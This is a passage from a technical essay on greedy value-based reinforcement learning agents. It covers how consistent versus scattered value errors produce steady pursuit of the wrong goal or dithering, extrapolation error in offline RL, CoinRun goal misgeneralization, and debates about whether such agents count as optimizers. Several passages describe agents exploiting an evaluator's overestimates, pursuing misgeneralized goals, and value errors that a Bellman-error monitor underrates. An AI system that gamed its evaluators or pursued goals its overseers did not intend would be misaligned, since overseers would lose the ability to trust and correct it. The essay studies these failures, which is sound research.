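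where the divergence is from the unselected model, and α and β are constants fitted to each small reward model. The rating peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n reaches the decline slowly. If the peak were at d = 2, it would take about 150 samples to get there, and by the formula about 24 million to lose the whole gain.

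Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that using an imperfect reward model to select among N samples can give worse results when N is too large. They also designed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this decline. The offline agents BCQ and EMaQ, which select actions using learned values, had already shown similar losses when allowed to maximize more strongly.

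In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against building agents whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent can achieve its aim by finding a plan that the evaluator overrates, and a more capable agent is better at finding one. The evaluator would therefore have to be right about every plan the agent could think of. Turner compares the agent to a child who cares about his mother's opinion of his behaviour, and so can gain by fooling her, unlike a child who cares about behaving well.

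Turner's distinction concerns what an agent does about its errors. An agent that cares about the outcome has a reason to distrust an unusually high estimate, whereas one that only wants a high estimate does not. This difference remains even if any agent that compares estimates is subject to the optimizer's curse, whatever it cares about.

The plain greedy rule makes no such allowance for error. But it gives an agent little room to seek out errors when it acts, since an Atari agent compares at most 18 values and can't construct a new action to exploit a flaw in Q. Most of the exposure comes from training, where each target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, so an overestimate there also raises the values of the actions that lead to it. In the corridor example, Q-learning taught the agent to go to an overrated room this way, although the agent never searched for one.

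## Steady pursuit and dithering outside the training distribution

A greedy agent can fail in two ways in situations unlike those it trained on. It may head for the wrong place from wherever it starts and stay there, or it may stall and turn back without getting anywhere. The first failure, *coherent pursuit*, is behaviour that one simple reward function predicts well from many starting states. Which failure occurs depends less on the size of the errors in the agent's learned values than on how the errors in neighbouring states fit together.

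### One wrong value in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the corridor has state values V and knows where each move leads. It looks one step ahead and takes the move with the highest r + γV(s′). If the value of cell 2 is raised from 0.656 to 1.5 and the other values stay the same, an agent that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 ends up staying in cell 2. An agent in cell 4 still walks to the goal, because cell 2 is two steps away and the agent looks only one step ahead. However large an isolated error is, it can attract the agent only from adjacent cells. Even with a value of 1,000, cell 2 would attract the agent only from cells 1 and 3.

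The error affects more cells if it has spread through the Bellman equation. Cells 1 and 3 are one step from cell 2, so their values become 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Cell 4 then becomes 1.215 and cell 5 becomes 1.094. The agent now goes to cell 2 from anywhere in cells 1 to 5. In cell 6 it still moves right, because the reward of 1 is more than the estimated value of 0.984 for moving left.

To compare the two cases, we can calculate how much extra reward per step would make each value correct:

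$$c(s) = V(s) - \max_a \left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

This correction is the implied reward minus the real one, so the greedy agent is optimal once we add c(s) to the reward for every move from s.

| Cell | Correct value | Isolated error: value | Move | Correction | Spread error: value | Move | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.590 | Right | −0.760 | 1.35 | Right | 0 |
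| 2 | 0.656 | 1.5 | Stay | 0.15 | 1.5 | Stay | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 | Left | −0.621 | 1.35 | Left | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Right | 0 | 1.215 | Left | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Right | 0 | 1.094 | Left | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Right | 0 | 1 | Right | 0 |

The spread error is equivalent to adding a bonus of 0.15 to the reward for each step the agent begins in cell 2. (Collecting 0.15 per step forever is worth 0.15/0.1 = 1.5.) An agent with these values behaves just like one that a designer rewarded for waiting in cell 2. Reproducing the isolated error requires the same bonus plus penalties of 0.62 in cell 3 and 0.76 in cell 1, because those cells have low values despite being next to a high-value cell.

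Errors that are consistent with one another therefore produce coherent pursuit, because the agent acts optimally for a simple reward from every starting cell. Inconsistent errors don't always produce dithering, though. An isolated error in one cell of a short corridor makes the values complicated but leaves the behaviour simple. Someone who saw only the agent's moves could explain them with a bonus of 0.09 per step in cell 2, which is enough to attract an agent from cell 3 but not from cell 4.

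Many unrelated errors do not produce steady pursuit. In a corridor of 300 cells, the correct values are below 0.0001 in any cell more than about 90 steps from the goal. If every value has an independent random error of about 0.01, the errors determine nearly every move in that region. About one cell in three then has a higher value than both its neighbours, and the agent stops at the first such cell it reaches, usually after a step or two. A reward function that predicted all these stopping places would need a separate entry for each.

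The agent can stop at these cells only because staying put is one of its actions. If we remove that action from the seven-cell corridor with the isolated error, the agent paces between cells 2 and 3 forever and earns no reward. In cell 3, moving left has an estimated value of 1.35, and in cell 2, the best move is back to the right, with an estimated value of 0.656. With the spread error, the agent would also pace around cell 2, because that is the best way to keep collecting a bonus there. A loop alone therefore doesn't prove that the values are inconsistent.

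### How errors come to agree

Training can spread an error in one cell to other cells. Suppose training repeatedly sets each cell's value to the highest r + γV(s′), but skips cell 2. After one round, cells 1 and 3 have a value of 1.35. Cell 4 reaches 1.215 in the second round, and cell 5 reaches 1.094 in the third. Further rounds don't change these values, which are shown in the right half of the table.

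The resulting errors are hard to notice. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied the *Bellman error* ε, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Training can measure this gap, whereas it usually can't measure the *value error* Δ, the distance from the true values. For a fixed policy, the two are related by

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

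Value errors of the same sign in successive states mostly cancel in the Bellman error. If every value is too high by 1 and γ is 0.9, the Bellman error is 0.1 in every state. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1.

The corrections in the corridor are also Bellman errors, but for an equation that contains a maximum. The spread error makes the six values wrong by a total of 2.82, over three times the 0.84 for the isolated error. But its corrections total only 0.15, compared with 1.53 for the isolated error. Someone who monitored training through the Bellman error would think the spread error was about a tenth the size of the isolated one.

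Fujimoto and colleagues found a similar reversal in standard test environments. They trained some networks to reduce the Bellman error directly and others to match targets from a frozen copy of the network. The first group had lower Bellman errors but less accurate values, even with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated.

Neural networks also introduce errors that training can spread. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) examined places where the true value changes sharply, as it might across a thin wall. A network tends to blur such a jump, and updates based on its own estimates then carry the blur into other states. Penedones and colleagues call this *leakage propagation* and prove that it must occur in a simple chain of states whenever the network's approximation is imperfect.

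Among errors in Q-values, those shared by all the actions in a state spread most easily. *Common-Mode Errors Limit Low-Timestep Deep Spiking Q-Networks* (2026) shows that a shared error enters the training target for the previous state directly, multiplied by γ, while errors that differ between actions enter only through the maximum. A shared error doesn't change the agent's choice in the state where it occurs, but it can change the choices that lead there, as the value of cell 2 does.

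### The CoinRun critic and the passable wall

In the game CoinRun, a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

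The actor in this actor-critic agent chose the moves, so the runs alone are weak evidence about the learned values. Langosco and colleagues therefore tested the critic separately on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the critic could predict return equally well from either. The values it learned fit a game in which reaching the wall earns the 10 points. When the coin is elsewhere, these values are wrong but still consistent with one another, like the spread error in the corridor.

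The researchers also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

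They point out that an actor that agreed with the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. A greedy agent using this critic would do the same. It would need a simulator of the game to look one step ahead, because the critic gives values only for states. At the wall, moving on would lead to a lower value, so the agent would stop there, or pace back and forth if it couldn't stand still. If the simulator also supplied the real reward, the agent would probably take a coin one step away, since no position in the game can be worth more than the coin's 10 points, but it would run past a coin two steps away.

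This prediction assumes that the values rise all the way to the wall. The 950 images show only that values are higher on average at the end of a level. A small peak along the way could stop a greedy agent early. The actor never compares values, so its steady run to the right isn't evidence against such peaks.

### Telling an agent from a device

An observer can easily mistake a lucky walk for pursuit, so Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with a statistical test, which builds on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment. Either an *agent* pursuing some reward function R produced the path, or a *device* did by following a fixed rule d that has no goal:

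$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

The weights η are prior probabilities over the possible reward functions and devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation fits its paths better on average than the device explanation.

The test was tried on a 20 × 20 grid. Each possible agent seeks one particular square, while each possible device senses only what is in front of it (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal) and has a fixed response to each. Both sometimes move at random, and the calculation averages over possible rates of random movement. The four kinds of path were scripted, so the experiment checked the test rather than a trained network. In the table, a lower score means a better fit.

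| Scripted behaviour | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly distinguishes an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that dithers, because a goal is a short explanation of a long path. Specifying one of 400 squares takes about 6 nats, however far away the square is, whereas specifying 20 separate moves, each in one of four directions, takes about 28.

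The test evaluates each path separately, so it doesn't require the agent to have the same goal every time. In the corridor with the isolated error, an agent that starts in cell 3 heads for cell 2, and one that starts in cell 4 heads for cell 7. Each path looks goal-directed, but the two goals differ. Coherent pursuit is a stricter standard because one simple reward has to account for both paths. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that useful prior probabilities over objectives are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

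### Loops in planning problems

Planning problems show how often greedy agents with learned values get stuck in loops. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) trained neural networks on small problems, such as stacking a few blocks or delivering a few packages, and tested them on larger ones. Each network estimates the number of steps to the goal, and the agent goes to the state with the lowest estimate among those it can reach in one move.

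The greedy agent solved 209 of 269 test problems. When the researchers forbade it to return to a state it had already visited, it solved 243. The difference was largest in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes move packages between cities. The plain agent solved none of the 28 Logistics problems, while the restricted agent solved 17. On the solved problems with a known optimal solution, the restricted agent took nearly ten times as many steps as necessary. The learned values contained some information about how to reach the goal, but not enough to keep the agent moving steadily towards it.

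These results come from networks that learned to satisfy an inequality:

$$V(s) \;\ge\; 1 + \min_{s'} V(s')$$

If this holds in every state except the goal, each greedy move lowers the estimate by at least 1, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. An agent that starts with an estimate of 40 must reach the goal within 40 moves, provided that only goal states have a value of zero and no state has a negative value. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) state the underlying condition more simply in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*: the greedy agent always succeeds if every move takes it to a state with a lower value.

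The estimates don't have to be accurate. Doubling every true distance satisfies the inequality and doesn't change any moves. But one estimate that is too low can violate it. If the estimated distance to the goal in the corridor were lower from cell 2 than from cell 4, the agent would step from cell 3 to cell 2, find only neighbours with higher estimates there and turn back.

Ståhlberg and colleagues also trained networks to satisfy the equation itself, V(s) = 1 + min V(s′), which only the exact distances satisfy. These networks did worse, solving 165 problems without the ban on revisiting states and 199 with it. They solved none of the 20 block-stacking problems, with or without the ban, while the networks trained on the looser condition solved all 20. Finding the shortest solution to such a problem is computationally hard, and the network couldn't learn to estimate its length correctly.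 The errors in its estimates sent the agent the wrong way.

A ban on revisits gives the agent a memory of where it has been, which the greedy rule lacks. The chess agent needed similar outside help to finish won games. But a ban only prevents loops, and an agent with poor value estimates may still wander through hundreds of new states before it finds the goal.

### Actions missing from fixed data

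Values are especially unreliable for actions that never appear in the training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, the paper that introduced BCQ, calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. It proves that Q-learning with a table of values, trained on a fixed dataset, converges to the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, recorded actions have the results seen in the data, while any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its value in the table before training.

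Suppose the recordings from the corridor include every move except staying put in cell 2, and the table starts with a value of 1.5 for that move. Training never changes this number, but uses it in the targets for moves that lead to cell 2. The result is exactly the spread error. In the imaginary environment, staying in cell 2 gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode, but in the real corridor it gives no reward and the episode continues, so the agent keeps choosing to stay.

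Nothing in the recordings contradicts these values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the data lacks even one action that the policy may later take, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data.

A neural network extrapolates the value of an unseen action from the actions it has seen, rather than giving it a fixed starting value. The estimate may be too high or too low, but picking the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* tested this with DDPG agents controlling Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. One agent collected experience while a second, using the same algorithm, learned from the same data without acting. The second did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the learner soon started to prefer actions the expert hadn't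 taken, and its value estimates diverged.

The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on several Atari games, existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than both that policy and a DQN that gathered its own experience. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did better than the other algorithms.

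Actions missing from the training data can also make an agent indecisive. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the cost of each action from optimal solutions to planning problems. Each solution contains only the best action in each state, so the networks never learned the cost of worse ones. Their predictions for the recorded actions were wrong by 0.5 to 2.2 steps on average, depending on the design. Their predictions for the other actions differed from these by less than one step on average and were often identical, so the agent in effect chose at random.

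Müller and colleagues fixed this by penalizing the network whenever it estimated an unrecorded action's cost at less than the optimal cost plus one step. With one network design, this raised the largest block-stacking problems the agent could handle from 5 blocks to 54. A network trained this way solved 58% of a set of competition problems, compared with 55% for an established planning program and 27% for a network that estimates state values. The agents couldn't revisit states, so these figures don't show how often they would have looped.

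### When behaviour is worse than the values

An agent with good values can still behave badly if something other than the greedy rule chooses its actions. Most offline agents with continuous actions have a separate actor, and turning the critic's values into this actor is called *policy extraction*. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three ways of doing it:

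- The actor imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values.
- The actor adjusts its actions to raise Q while staying close to the recordings, as in DDPG with an added imitation term.
- The agent takes the highest-valued of several proposals from an imitation model, as EMaQ does.

The choice of method often mattered more than the choice of value-learning algorithm. On a simulated walking task, the three methods scored 99, 191 and 140 with the same value-learning algorithm. Across 16 combinations of task and value-learning algorithm, the second method matched or beat the first in 15. The third, which is closest to the greedy rule, usually scored between the other two or near the better one.

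To find where the actors went wrong, Park and colleagues then compared each actor's choices with an expert's on the training states, on recorded states held back from training, and on the states the agent reached when acting on its own. When the agents continued training with new experience, in many tasks the error fell only on the states they reached themselves. More training did little to improve the actors' choices in familiar states, and performance depended mainly on how they handled unfamiliar ones.

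The critic often held useful information about new states that the actor wasn't using. In one test, the researchers kept Q fixed and nudged each action in the direction that raised Q, which took one extra line of code and improved results on many tasks. But small nudges to a trained actor's actions are a much milder form of maximization than a search over all actions, so the result doesn't show that an unrestricted greedy agent would have been safe with the same values.

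A later experiment, in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026), relied more heavily on the critic. The actor was trained only to imitate the recordings, and all improvement came from the critic, which picked the proposal with the highest estimated value. With one type of critic, average success over 30 tasks rose from 48% to 68%. In a task with two cubes, success was 5% with a single proposal, 77% when the critic chose among four and 62% when it chose among 32. A random choice among 32 proposals succeeded only 7% of the time, so almost all of the agent's success came from comparing values. The researchers attribute the lower success with 32 proposals to the few unfamiliar actions that a larger sample includes, which the critic tends to overvalue.

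Errors in the learned values become the main obstacle again when tasks are long. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) reduced the earlier difficulties as far as they could by using more flexible actors, simplified inputs and up to a billion recorded transitions. Standard methods still stopped improving well short of full success, and all of them failed completely at rearranging eight cubes.

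To find out why, they built a combination lock with hundreds or thousands of states in a row. In each state, one of two buttons moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action, so extrapolation couldn't be the cause. As the lock grew longer, ordinary DQN got worse faster than a version whose targets include the actual rewards from 64 steps before relying on an estimate. Each estimate inherits errors from the later estimate used to compute it, and the 64-step version has 64 times fewer estimates in a row.

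*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the chain by learning from fixed-length segments can make an optimal policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in a simple environment with unlimited data.

### Continued training and frozen critics

An agent that keeps learning can correct its estimate of an overvalued cell by visiting it, as it could with the room of 18 buttons. Suppose the agent with the isolated error is in cell 2 and updates the value of its current cell after every step, with a learning rate of 1. The first time it stays put, it receives no reward, and the value falls from 1.5 to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. After seven steps the value is 0.717, which makes staying look worse than moving right, so the agent leaves and walks to the goal.

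If training updates all the cells in every round, including cell 2, the error gets worse at first. After one round, an agent in cell 4 also turns left. After three rounds, cells 1 to 5 all have a value of 1.094. The error then shrinks from the goal backwards, and after nine rounds every value is correct. When training skipped cell 2, the same updates made the error permanent, because there were no real transitions from cell 2 to show that staying there gives no reward.

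Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. If the agent undervalues a good option and has another that yields the reward it expects, it may never try the good one except through a random move.

New experience also has to include the relevant differences from the original training. CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps without learning to seek the coin, because it was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. More steps on the original levels would have done little to change the agents' behavior, since the critic's predictions there were already good.

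A frozen critic doesn't change when its predictions are wrong. At each step in cell 2, it predicts a value of 1.5, but the agent gets no reward and a next state with a discounted value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The agent could calculate this discrepancy of 0.15, but the greedy rule doesn't use it. The next comparison therefore has the same numbers and the same result, so an agent with the spread error waits in cell 2 forever, and one that can't stay put keeps pacing.

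## Whether a greedy value-based agent is an optimizer with an objective

An agent that waits in cell 2 forever because one of its learned values is wrong takes the highest-valued action at every step but receives no reward. People who agree on every detail of how such an agent works can still disagree about whether it is an optimizer. This happened in 2019, in the online discussion of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, when one of the paper's authors debated the question with a researcher who studies the incentives that objectives create for AI systems. They used DQN as their test case.

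### The exchange about DQN

The researcher accepted that a trained system could end up with a different objective from the one that guided its training. Their doubt was about a second distinction Hubinger and colleagues drew, between the mesa-objective inside a system and the behavioural objective an observer infers. A tree behaves as if it maximizes the sunlight on its leaves, and this description helps predict its behaviour whether or not anything inside it searches. The researcher argued that a fully trained DQN likewise behaves as if it maximizes the game score, although it doesn't search when it picks a move.

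The researcher also doubted that the mesa-objective is the better guide in unfamiliar situations. A DQN agent will go on pursuing a high score for as long as its Q-function generalizes, so the behavioural objective can stay predictive. A planner's mesa-objective can stop being predictive if its learned model makes sensible predictions only in familiar situations, because knowing that the planner maximizes predicted return then doesn't tell us what it will do elsewhere.

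The author answered that any description of a system as an agent with an objective breaks down somewhere, and that knowing the system's internals helps us see where. If we know that a planner chooses actions by predicted return, we can expect the description to break down when the planner's model is wrong. We can't predict this from a description based on behaviour alone, because it doesn't explain why the behaviour fitted the objective.

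The author wasn't sure that DQN should count as a non-optimizer. It takes an argmax of Q, which is a rudimentary form of optimization, and if training goes well, Q literally represents the agent's objective. In the author's view, policy-gradient training is different because it favours agents that score well on an objective without requiring them to represent it. The author conceded that PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method) might have been a better example of a non-optimizer, but was quite confused about DQN's status and claimed only that one could plausibly call it an optimizer without calling PPO agents optimizers.

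The corridor example supports each side on one point. Suppose an observer watches the agent with the spread error, but only in episodes that start in cell 6. The agent always goes to cell 7, so the observer infers that reaching cell 7 is its objective and wrongly predicts that it will move right from cell 5. Someone who reads the agent's values sees the 1.5 in cell 2 and correctly predicts that it will move left. But if the error is isolated and the agent cannot stay put, it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. It still maximizes its values at every step, but that description is a poor summary of where the steps lead.

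A third participant objected to defining the behavioural objective as whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Nobody has specified whether the perfect method assumes that the agent is optimal or allows for biases, or how it chooses between reward functions that fit the data equally well. The second gap is serious for a greedy agent. "Seeks cell 7" and "avoids delay" lead to the same moves everywhere, so the choice between them would depend entirely on the method's tie-breaking rule.

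### The 2019 definition applied to the greedy step

Under a literal reading of the definition, the greedy step is a search, no matter how few actions there are. The comparison with PPO shows why it is harder to judge whether Q is an explicitly represented objective.

With a fixed list of actions, a PPO network also outputs one score per action, and the program either samples an action according to these scores or takes the highest-scoring one. PPO agents and greedy value-based agents can therefore both choose by taking a maximum, so if anything separates them, it is what the scores mean.

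Suppose a policy network for the corridor outputs 0 for left, 0 for stay and 5 for right in every cell. It makes the same moves as the agent with exact values. But if we treat its scores as Q-values with γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 0.5 for moving right in cells 1 to 5, 5 for moving right in cell 6, and −4.5 for everything else. The scores don't predict the returns in the corridor, and only their order within a cell affects the network's moves. The exact values also reflect distance, rising from 0.81 in cell 4 to 0.9 in cell 5 because the reward is one step closer.

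The author's argument relied on how Q is trained: programmers fit it to returns, or more exactly to targets that include the network's own estimates. Hubinger and colleagues, however, define an optimizer by its internal structure, so two identical networks must be classified the same way, however they were trained. The argument still works if we base it on the values themselves. A score represents an objective to the extent that it correctly predicts the return from some reasonably simple reward function. The exact values in the corridor meet this criterion, and so do the values with the spread error, although their reward function includes a bonus that the environment never gives. A table of dice rolls does not meet it, even though the same loop maximizes it.

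On this reading, a greedy agent with coherent values is a very simple optimizer. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because that term applies when training produces the optimization process, and programmers wrote DQN's action-selection loop.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-objectives because programmers don't specify them directly, and the same is true of Q. In DQN, programmers write the search procedure, but the agent learns the criterion, so it can learn a wrong one just as a mesa-optimizer can.

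A network that receives the screen and outputs a single action might learn to predict the return for each action internally and output the action with the highest prediction. It would behave exactly like DQN, but it would count as a mesa-optimizer because training produced the loop that compares the actions. One of the Sokoban networks comes close to this, because it learned a procedure in which paths compete. The difference matters mainly to someone inspecting the agent. A programmer can print DQN's scores before every move, whereas finding the scores in a learned loop takes the kind of work that researchers did on the Sokoban networks.

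### Selection within a step, control across steps

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thought that the 2019 paper had covered only half of the subject. His essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds:

- A *selection* process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end. Only the final output matters, and trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. An algorithm that tests many settings of a network's weights is an example.
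- A *control* process follows a single path through the world. It can't go back, each choice affects what it can do later, and it learns the full result only when it is too late to change it. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile.

The greedy agent is both a selection process and a controller. Within a step, it performs an extreme form of selection that Demski describes in passing, in which evaluation takes so little computation that the program can check every option and output the maximum. Across steps, it is a controller, because once it has moved from cell 4 to cell 3, it can't observe what would have happened if it had moved to cell 5 instead.

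The distinction between selection and control also explains why measuring the agent's optimization in bits was straightforward for one step and awkward for a whole path. A selection process has an explicit list of options and scores. A controller takes only one path, so we have to imagine the others it might have taken and choose a baseline for them. We may also have to infer its objective, if it isn't written down.

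Demski notes that the strongest known controllers, such as chess programs, contain a selection process. We can then judge such a program as a selector, by whether it finds options that score highly by its own evaluation, and as a controller, by whether it gets results in the real environment. A greedy agent is always a perfect selector, because it never misses the highest score on its list. It fails only as a controller, as when it walks to cell 2, shuffles its pieces in a won position, or drives its trucks in circles.

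A reader of the essay suggested that anything that optimizes internally also optimizes its surroundings. Another objected that a search always depends on some model of the world, so a system with a false model may search without optimizing anything outside itself. The greedy agent that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 is a simple example. The first reader answered that the claim might still hold if the program's internal state counts as part of what it optimizes, but wasn't sure that counting it was useful.

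*Selection vs Control* ranks some controllers by how agent-like they seem, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. Plants and missiles may run no search, and Demski thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. He argues that a learned controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, though not by planning a betrayal in advance. The CoinRun actor, which ran skilfully past the coin, is a mild example of such misalignment if it has no hidden search.

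### Search as general problem solving

John Wentworth's criterion is stricter, because it requires a search process to handle many different objectives. Critics in the same discussion objected that it is still too broad, because it seems to include lookup tables and Gauss–Jordan elimination, a fixed procedure for solving linear equations that never evaluates a candidate solution. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems, and that generality is what matters for the argument about mesa-optimizers. If a network suddenly acquired a general search procedure, it could apply that procedure to all kinds of tasks, and its abilities might jump.

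The greedy agent fails both this test and the devaluation test because it needs new values for a new objective. QT-Opt's robots score 128 candidate actions per decision, but they also fail because all the scores come from a Q-function for grasping. A goal-conditioned agent does somewhat better, but it can't follow an instruction to visit cell 2 and then cell 6 unless it has also learned values for that sequence.

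On this view, generality is a property of the whole agent. A corridor planner that looked only two steps ahead could immediately use a new reward for any nearby cell, with far fewer calculations than QT-Opt makes for a single grasp.

### The intentional stance

The researcher in the DQN exchange appealed to the *intentional stance* of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the tree computes how to reach the light or evolution did the computing in advance. Nor does it matter that training amortized most of the optimization in DQN. A greedy agent with accurate values therefore has a goal in the full sense, and so does a trained actor that makes the same moves.

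In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why he and his co-authors defined optimizers by mechanism rather than behaviour. They wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Behaviour in training isn't enough to estimate this, because a network that pursues an objective and one that follows a set of heuristics may act identically during training and differently afterwards. Which of them training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies that favour one solution over another when both fit the data, and these act on the network's internals. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that training selects mostly for behaviour and that we understand little about networks' internals, so the behavioural question might be easier to answer. Hubinger agreed that internals are poorly understood, but said that two networks that behave identically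 in training still can't be told apart by that behaviour.

We know in advance that a greedy agent chooses the action with the highest score, but not which scores it has learned. We couldn't tell from the original CoinRun levels whether the critic valued the coin or the wall.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) starts from the opposite position, arguing that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent apart from whether treating it as one is useful to some observer. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that he mostly agreed, but that the essay understated how insufficient the intentional stance is for AI alignment. In reply, jbkjr accepted that the stance can't by itself make the case that such systems are dangerous. It does clarify what is missing, which is an account of the mechanisms that make a system's apparent goals carry over to new situations. The corridor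 example supplies a small part of that account for greedy agents, whose apparent goal carries over when the errors in neighbouring states fit together.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They begin with a utility function U that the agent might be pursuing. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This produces a family of model agents that pursue U with every possible degree of competence. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better the best-fitting member of the family predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does:

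$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here n is the number of available actions and β sets how strongly the model agent favours high utility. For a single decision, the model agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β 𝔼[U | s, a]).

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, which gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 otherwise. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, which also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of its choices is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score,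 because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They mention that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

Provably, rescaling the utility function doesn't change the goal-directedness score, and an agent scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. The first property matters because simply inserting U into the exponential formula would give the mouse a higher score just because the cheese's utility was doubled.

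A greedy agent with exact values takes the only optimal action on each of its six moves from cell 1 to cell 7. Its MEG for reaching cell 7 within six moves is therefore 6 log 3, or 6.6 nats. This equals the 9.5 bits of optimization power computed earlier, because both are measured relative to random choice. A planner or a trained actor that makes the same six moves gets the same score, so we can't use MEG to determine whether anything inside the agent compares options.

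Choices between equally good actions add nothing to the MEG score, because the model agent picks among them at random. A chess agent that shuffles its pieces in a won position therefore does not score lower on goal-directedness towards winning unless the shuffling risks the win. MEG measures how well an objective explains the choices that affect how well it is achieved, rather than progress towards it.

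We often don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a class of utility functions, and the choice of class greatly affects the result. Suppose an experimenter puts the corridor agent in one of cells 1 to 6 at random and records one move. In a narrow class, utility depends on how close the agent's next cell is to some target cell. A wider class allows any bonus or penalty for each cell, together with its effect on later rewards.

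| Agent's values | Best explanation in the narrow class | MEG per move, narrow class | MEG per move, wide class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Moves towards cell 7 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Spread error | Moves towards cell 2 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Isolated error | Moves away from cell 3 or cell 4 | 0.21 | 1.10 |

With the wide class, all three agents get the maximum score, since each is optimal once we add the right corrections to the reward. With the narrow class, the agent with the spread error scores only slightly higher than the one with the isolated error. The spread-error agent loses most of its points in cell 6, where it still moves right to collect the real reward. A class that adds one bonus to the real reward would explain this agent's behavior perfectly, but would not explain the isolated-error agent's behavior from every starting cell. MEG can therefore pick out coherent pursuit only if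 someone first decides which objectives count as simple. In the agent-versus-device test, the same decision is made through the choice of prior probabilities.

### Verdicts by definition

The definitions conflict partly because they classify different things. The table compares the greedy agent with a trained actor and a planner that has an accurate model.

| Account | What decides the case | Greedy agent | Trained actor | Planner |
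|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition | Searching candidates with an explicit objective | Arguably an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer | No, unless its network searches | Yes |
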